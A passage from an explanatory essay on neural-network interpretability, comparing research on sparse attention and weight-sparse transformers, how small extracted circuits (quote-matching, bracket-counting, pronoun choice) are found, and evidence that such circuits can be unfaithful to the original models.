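and the closed positions hold the other 93%. Changing those 50 tokens could change the open weight several times over, without any connection to them in the plot. The numbers are invented, and trained scores may be much further apart. But the attribution graphs could not reveal such an effect in any case, because the method treats attention weights as fixed when it calculates an arrow. The closed connections have a score of exactly zero under that assumption, not in the full computation.

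The transcoders also add some uncertainty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known workings, that transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. Such an error would produce a picture like the one in the "large" example, where five heads work side by side, though it may not have occurred there. Removing the five connections from the sparse model itself would be a useful check.

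### Zeros in the parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code with most of their parameters fixed at zero. The "weights" in the title are these parameters, not attention weights. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to the rest of the network. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

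One circuit determines whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early feed-forward network produces two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The whole circuit has nine connections.

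Another circuit shows that attention doesn't have to be sparse for a head to be understandable. This circuit chooses between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list. Its first head attends almost evenly to the entire text and averages a signal for open brackets, which measures how deeply the list is nested. A plot of that head's attention would look uninformative, yet Gao and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to predict a failure. They expected that in a very long list, the average would become diluted and the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

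These models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Barez and colleagues, including Draye, reported in late 2026 that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Sparse attention has so far worked in larger models and with much less computation.

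Smaller circuits can also mislead readers about the models they came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller, then compared the circuits with the original models. In one model, a head attended strongly from the last word to a person's name to choose between "he" and "she". In the extracted circuit, the same head attended evenly to every word and still gave the right answer, because the only values left in the circuit were those that responded to names.

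The search could even find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits, not the sparse training. Draye and colleagues rank heads instead of searching for the best combination, so they are less likely to find a small circuit by chance. But they also tried freezing the unused parts both at zero and at an average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Drori made a similar choice that favoured small circuits, and later thought it might have made them less faithful.

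### Which inputs mattered, and how many parts to examine

The findings of Meister and colleagues and of Draye and colleagues are compatible because they answer different questions about different models.

| | Meister and colleagues | Draye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention is sparse | In one layer, above an encoder that mixes words | In every layer |
| What they asked | Do the weights point to the influential inputs? | How many heads and connections does a behaviour need? |
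| How they measured it | Gradients and word removal | Replacing or freezing parts of the model |
| What they found | No consistent improvement | Far fewer connections and somewhat fewer heads |

The size of a model's circuit doesn't determine whether each state stands for one word or mixes many. A small circuit makes it easier to trace a behaviour through the model, because there are fewer parts to examine. It helps much less if someone looks only at the last layer's attention plot, because a smaller circuit doesn't make the plot's labels more accurate.

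Sparsity in every layer might help with the labels too. Meister and colleagues studied a single sparse layer, and the encoder beneath it could mix words freely. In the sparse GPT-2, words can mix only through open connections. Over all layers and heads, a position in a 64-token text has an average of 10 to 20 open connections leading into it, compared with 4,680 under ordinary causal attention. An investigator could follow the open connections backward from the prediction and list every token whose content could have reached the prediction through them. For the prediction "small", the list should include "opposite" as well as "large".

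Draye and colleagues did not test whether such lists match the inputs whose removal changes the prediction. Meister and colleagues' measures would suit that test if it also covered the tokens behind closed gates, which can still have an effect through the denominator.
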